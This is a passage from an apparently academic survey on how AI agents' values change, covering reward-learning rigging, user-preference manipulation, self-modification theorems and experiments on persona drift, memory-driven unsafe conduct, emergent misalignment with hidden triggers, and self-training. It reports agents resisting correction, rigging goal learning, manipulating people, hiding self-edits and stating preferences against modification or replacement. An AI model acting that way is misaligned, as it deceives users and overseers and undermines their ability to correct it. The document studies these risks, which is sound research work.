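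Armstrong does not know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger condition, and he concedes that the condition may be too strong to be useful. Such an agent would also have no special interest in learning its values, and would ask about them only when an answer could improve its decisions. Adding such an interest would upset the balance again, although Armstrong thinks the effect would at least be easy to estimate.

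He also offers a cruder design, in which the agent is indifferent to changes in its values. When it receives a signal to replace utility function u with v, its overall utility becomes

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

plus a constant. The second term takes away what the agent expects to gain under v, and the third compensates it for what it would have gained under u. If the nursing-home robot expects 10 units under its old standard and 6 under the new one, the total after the change is 6 − 6 + 10 = 10. It gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change.

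The same compensation gives the robot no reason to protect what it will value later. Suppose the new standard depends on the patients' consent records, which contribute 5 of the expected 6 units, and deleting them now would raise the old utility by 0.1. The robot deletes them because its total after the change is then 1 − 1 + 10.1 = 10.1, rather than 10. Armstrong accepts that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, since indifference requires this. He also mentions that it might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, or might build subordinate agents without one. He wants the agent to be indifferent only to legitimate updates, so its designers have to decide beforehand which updates count as legitimate.

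### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these problems into general properties of a learning process. They describe the process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. It is riggable if the agent's policy π can change the reward function it expects to end up with, that is, if

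Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R

depends on π. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ runs over the possible environments.

Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor reward function gives 1. If the parents always agree, the child learns a fact about the world by asking either of them, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable.

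Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function turns out to be correct:

| Action | Score under the banker's function | Score under the doctor's function | Function the child adopts | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions, but the child asks the mother because it compares 9 under one function with 1 under the other. It accepts a guaranteed loss under both functions to acquire the one that is easier to satisfy.

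Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a loss if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that an optimal agent accepts one. The child's mistake is therefore not unique to the numbers in the example.

An unriggable process can still lead an agent to swap its goal for an easier one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that changes its goal to losing. The chance that it ends up trying to make White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses the button, because losing at chess is easier than winning. Uninfluenceability rules this out. Armstrong and colleagues show that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable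 one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This result offers limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may use odd reward functions. In one version of the career example, one of these functions is one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's.

The researchers also tested simple Q-learning agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move lost an agent 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent learned to ask neither and walked straight to the money. It calculated its reward as 4.9 because it still gave the banker's function a weight of one half, but its correct score was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process collected the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In another version, the mother was certain to say "banker", yet the riggable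 agent still walked over to ask her before taking the money.

The uninfluenceable agents in these tests relied on a counterfactual. If an agent's goal is whatever reward function someone writes down in an hour's time, the agent can set its own goal by writing one itself. If its goal is instead what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it learns nothing about its goal from a reward function it forged. For the nursing-home robot, the corresponding standard would be what patients would think of reports if they had never met the robot. This protects against manipulation, but it also excludes anything patients have legitimately learned from living with the robot.

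Armstrong and colleagues admit that an uninfluenceable learning process has another drawback, which is that its designers must settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The designers must fix the rule for learning values, though not the values themselves. Outside the simulation, Chaput's editable judges would make the learning process influenceable if the learners could affect what the designers decide.

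### People whose preferences change

Even an agent that learns a person's preferences accurately faces a problem if it can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of reinforcement learning by giving the person a cognitive state φ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the outside world s and the person:

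P(s′, φ′ | s, φ, a)

The reward function R_φ depends on φ, so the same person may judge the same action differently before and after the agent has influenced them. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the model doesn't determine what the agent ought to do.

In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the system counts each rating at the time Bob gives it, n steps of exposure are worth

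−100 + 100(n − 1)

which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on users' clicks come closest to this objective. The nursing-home robot that wears its patients down has the same incentive if it counts each day's complaints on the day they arrive.

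A designer might instead learn Bob's preferences at the start and hold them fixed. This protects Bob if he initially dislikes conspiracy theories, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under those preferences keeps him one and brings him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that periodic retraining may not solve it, because a person the system has kept in one state may express the same preference again.

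A system that keeps serving a person's initial preferences can still change that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates every further step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

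| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences and still change the person |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improvements the system could bring, and can still reward harmful influence |
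| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would without the system | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The version of the person that the designer considers correct | Requires a moral choice, and can still lead the person away from that version |
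| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become, none of which may do worse than under inaction | May permit nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. If exposure meant persuading a frightened patient to accept reports about serious falls, many people would approve of the influence they object to in Bob's case, even though the numbers would be the same. Stopping all influence on people's values would also prevent a therapy program from helping anyone.

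Shortening the period over which a system plans is only a partial remedy. A system trained over two steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses trust later, and a system that plans further ahead can take that loss into account.

### Goal preservation and self-modification

The agents discussed so far change their values through other people. An agent that can edit its own program could change its values directly, but Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that it usually would not. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it, so an agent that judges a proposed edit by its present goal will tend to reject any edit that replaces that goal. He thought almost all systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification, with some exceptions.

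Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalized this argument for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked what happens without that restriction. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. They distinguish three kinds of agent by how the agents evaluate the future.

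Suppose the nursing-home robot's utility function scores each day from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fewer patient complaints. The robot averages 0.8 and discounts each later day by a factor of 0.9, so its present policy is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. It could edit the function to score every day 1. From the next day, it would have no reason to avoid complaints, and it would average only 0.2 by the original function.

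| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy assumed for later days | Value of editing | Value of not editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or edited, with the same result | 10 | 8 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one that will really be in force | 2.6 | 8 |

The hedonistic robot edits the function because it expects a perfect score every day. The ignorant robot is indifferent because it assumes it will keep behaving as before, and it may damage itself by accident. The realistic robot expects one more ordinary day followed by bad ones, worth 0.8 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.6, so it does not edit the function.

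Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. At each step, choosing a next policy that acted badly after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent would not choose it. Unlike Hibbard's result, theirs covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

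Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong initial utility function, because it preserves its goals. If learning would change that function, the agent also has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It would then adopt a learn-then-freeze design on its own, at a time it chose. It may also stop exploring, because trying actions it rates as worse usually lowers its expected utility. QSOM relies on such exploration to recover from errors.

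The theorem applies to the learning agents described earlier only within two limits. Everitt and colleagues do not count Q-learning's ordinary updates as self-modification, because they treat the whole procedure, including its updates, as a single policy that depends on the agent's history. By their definition, QSOM never modifies itself, although its table of values changes at every step. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent's own program, so a realistic robot might leave its utility function alone and still disconnect the telephone that patients use to complain.

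### Small errors in choosing a successor policy

The agents in the theorem always choose the best available action, which no agent in a complex environment is likely to do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that come close. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one. With a discount factor γ and a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, the future value that such an agent may have lost through self-modification by step t is at most

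min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The second figure is the total possible gain. The first grows exponentially because the agent discounts later losses more heavily. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) · δ at the start, so a disastrous modification far enough in the future falls within the agent's small margin of error.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the most an agent can earn is 10. The bound on its losses starts at 0.01, passes 0.1 at step 23 and reaches 10 at step 67, after which it guarantees nothing. With γ at 0.99, the bound reaches the maximum an agent can earn at step 918. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that they do not expect every such agent to do this badly. But they construct an agent whose losses come close to the bound, so nobody could prove a much better guarantee without further assumptions.

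Other imperfections turn out to be less dangerous over time. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world or too strong a preference for early rewards. If it optimises perfectly, the possible loss is the same with or without self-modification, and it does not increase. With an error of 0.01 per step in the utility function and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most

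2 · 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2

at any time. The agent keeps making the same small mistake because it has no reason to turn itself into one that would make larger mistakes by its own lights.

### What freezing removes and leaves

These results support freezing in one respect. According to Tětek and colleagues, an agent that cannot modify itself and is within ε of the best choice in every situation stays within ε. If the same agent could replace its own policy, its performance might deteriorate exponentially, and freezing prevents this. But all the self-modification theorems measure performance by the original utility function. If patients' views on privacy change, the frozen robot will still be within ε of the best way to satisfy their old views.

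The benefit also depends on denying the agent write access to its parameters. With the update rule U switched off, a robot that has this access can still modify itself by editing the file that contains θ, if its fixed policy selects that action.

Freezing also removes live rigging, provided that nothing else in the system continues to learn values. The agent in the cake or death problem can have fixed parameters while the probabilities it assigns to the two utility functions, which are stored in memory, change. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman's agent has the same structure. Such an agent may still gain by avoiding a question if its rule for updating values ignores answers that the agent can predict. To prevent rigging, a designer must therefore either freeze the stored probabilities too or make the process that updates them uninfluenceable.

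A frozen agent can still influence people, because it can do so without changing itself. For example, a robot trained with simulated patients who gradually stop complaining may learn to report on everybody every day. If its makers then freeze it, it will do the same to real patients, even though it no longer learns from them. Freezing the robot doesn't undo the effect that the incentive had on its behaviour during training.

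This influence can reach the next developer update. Let θ_n be the parameters of the nth version of the robot and D_n the feedback that its makers collect while it is in service. The next version has the parameters

θ_(n+1) = F(θ_n, D_n)

where F stands for the makers' retraining procedure. Each version is frozen, but D_n depends on what that version did, so the series as a whole is a learner that updates once a year, say. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients have come to object to reports, but half of those 60 have given up complaining after months of daily reports. The makers count 30 objections, conclude that most patients are content, and train the next robot to keep reporting. No individual robot has changed its values, yet the robots have helped to keep an outdated norm in force. It is the same difficulty that Carroll and colleagues raise about periodic retraining.

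Whether a frozen robot would steer its makers on purpose depends on what its training rewarded. If every training episode ended before the next update, the robot had no chance to learn that influencing an update could bring it more reward. It could still distort the makers' feedback as a side effect. The makers can reduce both risks by asking for feedback from people who have never lived with the robot, such as patients about to enter the home. This approximates the counterfactual that Armstrong and colleagues propose, though newcomers may not know enough about the robot to judge it.

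Building a successor is a more direct way around a freeze. A robot that configures its successor chooses a future policy, as an agent does in the model by Everitt and colleagues. A realistic robot would choose a successor that serves its own utility function, while an ignorant one might choose carelessly. Tětek and colleagues count influencing a future AI's development as an indirect form of self-modification, along with manipulating the human controller. A machine whose own parameters never change could therefore contribute to the gradual deterioration they describe, as each generation chooses the next.

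The second premise of the charge against machine ethics, that the hard problems of stability arise only while an agent continues to learn or alter itself, is therefore too strong. Some of these problems do disappear when learning stops. But fixing values too early can cause lock-in, and an agent can influence people, updates and successors without any change to its parameters.

### Assumptions that present systems do not meet

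The theory applies only partly to current machine-ethics systems, because most of the prototypes have no way to rig the process that sets their values. GenEth cannot choose which ethicists to consult, Delphi predicts judgements without planning to affect them, and the buildings in the smart grid cannot influence when their rewards change. These systems avoid rigging because their environments are narrow, and they might not avoid it in wider ones.

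The formal agents also know a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the learning process. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows what each modification would do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. But a system does not always need such knowledge. The agents on the grid with the two parents could repeat the situation many times, so they discovered by trial and error that avoiding questions increased their reward. A robot that met thousands of patients might discover a form of influence that increased its reward in the same way, with no concept of rigging.

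Both self-modification papers assume that an agent can make almost any modification at any time, and that modifications don't directly affect the environment. In a nursing home, staff who noticed that the robot had edited its own program would probably switch it off. Foreseeing this could deter the robot from making the edit, or give it a reason to hide it. Tětek and colleagues leave out any mechanism by which people could correct the agent, and suggest that including one might lead to more optimistic results. Their bound also requires a known ε, so designers can't apply it unless they can say how far a robot's policy is from the best one.

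Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows how a person's preferences respond to every action, but a real designer would know less. They also compare each policy with inaction, which is hard to define once a system is part of daily life. For example, nobody knows exactly how patients would feel about privacy in a home that had never had a robot. The model also describes only one person, whereas many people share a moral norm. Carroll and colleagues think the model would extend easily to the combined preferences of a group.

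Language models fit the theory least well. An agent built on one may be able to edit files, write programs and persuade people, so it can have opportunities to influence its own values that the machine-ethics prototypes lacked. But nobody gave it an explicit utility function to consult before acting, and its choices may vary with the wording of a request. The theorems don't establish whether such an agent would protect the values it acquired in training, because they assume that it has a definite utility function.

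## Experiments on value change in language models

Researchers infer a language model's values from its answers and actions, because they cannot read them from a utility function. They usually give the model the same questions or tasks before and after some change and count the harmful responses, often with another language model as the judge. Some researchers change only the text the model works from, such as the conversation so far or a record of past experience, while others change the model's weights by training it further.

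Either kind of experiment can reveal self-influenced value change, but only if the model's own behaviour helped produce the text or training data that changed its values. In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the text or data themselves.

### Drift during a conversation

Pre-training on a huge collection of text enables a language model to imitate many characters, and post-training teaches it to keep to one, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) keep to this character. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while responding. The Assistant Axis is the direction v from the average activation across the roles to the average activation in the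 assistant character. If h is the activation during a later response, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how close the model is to the assistant character.

Other language models then played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant's character when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, even without attempts to trick them.

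The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. In one example, a user told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and it supplied unethical information. After several ordinary how-to questions, its position was back in the normal range, but its behaviour had only partly returned to normal, since it still helped with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

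Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant's character makes a model more harmful by assigning it a role in the first turn and making a harmful request in the second. The correlation between distance and harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmful answers. The role also matters. A model playing a demon is about as far from the assistant as one playing an angel, but it gives more harmful answers. This test used assigned roles, whereas the evidence linking harm to unprompted drift comes from case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea.

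The researchers could also hold a model in place without retraining it. Their method, activation capping, replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest projection they allow. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the projection falls to 2, the formula adds 3v and restores it to 5, and if the projection is above 5, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign a malicious role by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller elsewhere. Still, the method shows that designers can restrict a model's behaviour more tightly than by fixing its weights alone.

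Models can also drift back towards their trained character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes models instructed to be sarcastic or cold. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic models became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, as each returned towards its default. Values can fade similarly. In *Model vs. User* (2026), conversations began with a strong expression of the value the model favoured, then settled at a milder level, closer to the user's. Under one condition, steering a model towards a chosen value worked early on, but the effect weakened well before the end in two of the three models.

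This could be a problem for a manufacturer who builds the nursing-home robot on a frozen language model and states the new privacy norm only in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The robot might respect the norm at first but return to its trained habit during a long conversation. However, the experiments concern tone and broad values, and the robot may follow a specific rule more consistently.

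*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral deviation grew over successive adversarial exchanges, most in DeepSeek-v3 and least in LLaMA-3-8B, and interprets this as an accumulating effect. The finding by Lu and colleagues suggests that deviation may instead have grown because later messages applied more pressure.

Most of the pressure in these experiments comes from users or researchers, so the experiments are poor evidence of how a model influences itself. Conversations between a model and a copy of itself are better evidence, because the model's own words become its input. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of such a conversation. The change need not outlast the conversation, because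 a new one starts with the same weights and no record of the old one.

### Memory that changes a frozen model's conduct

Stored memory can carry a change in behavior into later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of software problems and condensed its experience into written strategies, while its weights stayed the same. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 of them without the strategies in its prompt but only 87 with them, and the number of successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor produced output that counted as a successful attack.

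Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience without reflecting on it. Another possible explanation is that a long block of coding advice makes any request look like routine work. Comparing the advice with equally long text on another topic would help decide between these explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had earned high ratings in more than 60 per cent of cases, even though it now harmed the user or the business. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe. However, the researchers wrote the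 records, so the models were not being influenced by their own past actions.

A further version of the experiment does involve self-influence. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored its own experiences. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The agent's own action had produced the experience that changed its later conduct, as when the nursing-home robot wears its patients down and then learns from their silence. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model in one simulated job, and each test had only ten requests, so a single request could shift the result by ten percentage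 points.

As a remedy, Shao and colleagues tried instructing the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent then refused 107 of the 160 malicious requests, up from 87 but still well short of 159. In the cases about ratings, unsafe choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average.

Removing the memory should work better if the designer knows which stored text is responsible. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with GPT-4.1-mini in which the researcher replaced a cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour did not return to its starting point, because the memories still encouraged decisiveness. The nursing-home robot could have the same problem if its manufacturer corrected its instructions but kept a year of earlier records.

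All these agents are frozen under the definition of learn-then-freeze design, because their parameters θ never changed. Memory, which let the nursing-home robot keep up with its patients, can also worsen a frozen agent's moral conduct.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

If a frozen agent's conduct no longer suits the people it serves, its makers can retrain it. Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on moral rewards to change its moral behaviour, but training can also cause moral change as a side effect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, claiming that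 AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of open questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, which suggests that more capable models may not be easier to update safely.

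Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained to accept harmful requests did so without becoming misaligned in other areas. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intention the training examples appear to show. An assistant appears malicious if it slips security flaws into code without telling anyone, but not if the user requested them.

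Training data can make a model misaligned without containing anything recognisably immoral. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then removed the instructions from the resulting data. The numbers often included ones with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on this data, most strongly when the test questions were formatted like the training data. In another experiment, a model was misaligned only if the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

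Suppose the nursing-home robot's manufacturer retrains it on examples of the new privacy norm, and in many of them the robot hides a patient's fall because the annotators misunderstood the rule. The robot might learn the wrong rule about falls and also become less honest about medicines or money. Betley and colleagues report a study by other researchers in which emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure examples made up at least 75 per cent of the training data, and subsequent training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. A few mistakes in a large dataset might therefore do little damage. But they also report a study in which training on bad medical advice or similar material produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent, and a care robot's data could plausibly contain bad medical advice.

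Researchers disagree about why this narrow training has such broad effects. One group found an internal feature associated with a toxic character. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, and unrelated questions then activate it. On this view, the model has taken on a different character as well as a new skill. Others increased or reduced misalignment by adding or subtracting directions in the activations, which fits the same explanation. Post-training cannot be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had only gone through pre-training.

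More recent work is less confident in the character explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this explanation relies on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and instead examines how similarly the model represents different data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its individual answers would be afterwards, which suggests that the harm is uneven and partly predictable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open and proposes tests of eight harmful behaviours, each with a matched harmless training set. It measures the change from the original model, since a score taken only after training could include faults that were already there.

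In these experiments, the researchers chose the data and imposed the update, so emergent misalignment is evidence about the risks of developer updates, not about self-influenced value change. It also does not show that a model has adopted settled malicious values. The retrained GPT-4o gave acceptable or incoherent answers 80 per cent of the time, and it gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of program code. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice.

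### Agents that train on their own output

In Absolute Zero, a method for training a model without outside data, one model invents programming problems and then solves them. It is rewarded for inventing problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly. Shao and colleagues found that four such models, all based on Qwen2.5, became less safe, as did an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B that trained on tasks it created. They tested two models every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps of training, without the sudden collapse they saw in their experiments with memory.

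These results involve self-influence, because the models produced their own training data. They are more worrying than emergent misalignment in one respect, since the decline occurred even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A further round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. But two of the four Absolute Zero models started as base models, which had no post-training, so their decline cannot be a loss of values learned in post-training.

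Another agent, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by working on tasks that matched its recent failures. Before this self-training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterward it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues describe this as forgetting, which fits better than a change of goal, since the agent was learning to complete tasks and refusing did not help it do that.

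The formal theory of goal preservation doesn't apply to such agents. An Absolute Zero model has no opportunity to reject an update, so it is closer to the ignorant agent described by Everitt and colleagues than to the realistic one.

Designers could supply the missing check by testing each update before they accept it, but a test of performance alone would miss a moral decline. Shao and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and let a program search for the best way to arrange the model's steps in coding tasks. The winning arrangement produced three answers and selected one. It looked harmless, but with it the model refused 9 of 160 malicious requests, down from 58, apparently because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers and the most detailed ones were often the most harmful.

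Recent papers on systems whose updates are checked still mostly report gains in performance. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights, checks the result and undoes edits that fail. After one edit, it wasted 145 fewer steps over 48 attempts at a task. *G-CAST* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose developers test every new version before using it. They rejected three versions of the model and two of the reward. A version they left fixed became substantially worse as the agent's tools and procedures expanded, so freezing a model can hurt its performance when the job changes. But a nursing-home robot could pass an efficiency test by reporting missed meals faster, even if it ignored its patients' objections.

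The result also depends on what the environment rewards. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), agents that repeatedly gained from breaking their trained constraints followed them less over time, and misconduct spread as agents imitated one another. These experiments concern self-influence through feedback after deployment, but in settings designed to reward misconduct. They show that such rewards can weaken trained constraints, but not how often agents encounter them in real work.

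*SEABench* (2026) also criticises the study by Shao and colleagues for relying on existing tests, which miss dangers that depend on context or develop over a long period. It proposes a benchmark for agents that revise their memory, skills and control files without changing their weights. The benchmark is meant to establish whether these revisions caused a given failure. The criticism is reasonable. An agent that fails a test after 100 rounds may have changed, or it may have already failed the same test at the start.

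### Models that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change its stated values by editing the text that describes them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, which started empty. A model could draft a prompt, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare the process finished. Over 54 runs, the models were told to do whatever they liked, to make themselves happier or to make themselves better.

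The models differed most in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the process finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand until it reached 101 versions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted even as the wording kept changing.

This result is weaker support for the theoretical prediction that agents preserve their goals than it first appears. The weights never changed, so the same underlying model wrote every version, which may be why the values in the prompts were stable. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, and a model could become less honest in its behavior while still writing prompts that praise honesty.

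*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents, all built on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent began with a description of its values and moral limits. These descriptions ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and each agent could revise a copy of its own after reflecting on its memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

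Revisions were rare. In a separate test, lowering the amount of experience needed to trigger reflection raised the number of agents that revised their descriptions from one out of 25 to five. Ng and colleagues caution that a revised description is not evidence of a lasting value. When a ruthless agent adds a limit that protects others, it may be learning from hardship, or it may be reverting to its post-training, as with the sarcastic models that became kinder. The experiment didn't include agents without assigned characters, so it can't separate these explanations.

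Both experiments study how models influence changes in their own stated values. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) also measures performance. It compares coding agents assigned different values, such as openness and conservation. When the agents could update their values at every iteration, the differences between their scores shrank to about a third. Agents that began with openness did worse than those that had to keep it, while agents that began with conservation did better. It is unclear from the scores whether the agents' values became more alike or had less effect on their work.

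### Stated preferences and settled values

An agent that wanted to keep its values would presumably resist attempts to change them. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests how easily training can produce such a preference. Fine-tuning gave models different descriptions of what they are, and the models then made choices about their own modification, replacement and copying, and about how to set up a successor. Some versions rejected changes to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than the original models did, even when their description contained no goals. The choices were hypothetical and single-turn, and no model had access to tools or its own weights, so the results concern only stated preferences.

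Some models have also acted during training in ways that preserved their existing values, but *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cautions that this behaviour alone does not show drift across updates.

A value counts as settled only if it shows up in conduct as well as in answers, survives changes of wording and format, and lasts beyond a single conversation. Few of the experiments test all three. The study of memory by Shao and colleagues measures choices, but mostly in written cases. Betley and colleagues find that format matters a good deal. Short experiments also do not show what happens over many generations of updates, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the persistence of authorised goals as an open question.

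A better test of self-influence would compare two copies of the same agent, one that learns from ratings of its own conduct and one that learns from an equal number of ratings of other agents' conduct in the same kinds of situation. The likely cause would be the learning procedure if both copies became less safe, and self-influence if only the first did. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds had no such second copy, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have learned the same behavior from another agent's records.

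## What deployed systems show about fixing, updating and live learning

Delphi is one of the very few machine-ethics systems that the public has used. Most evidence from deployment comes from commercial products whose makers did not set out to build moral agents. These products still flatter, insult, advise and persuade people, so a change in their behaviour can matter morally.

### Tay and its "repeat after me" function

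In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to individual users. The recordings would count as stored memory. The claim that Tay would become smarter also suggests continual learning, but Microsoft could have achieved this by retraining the chatbot from time to time.

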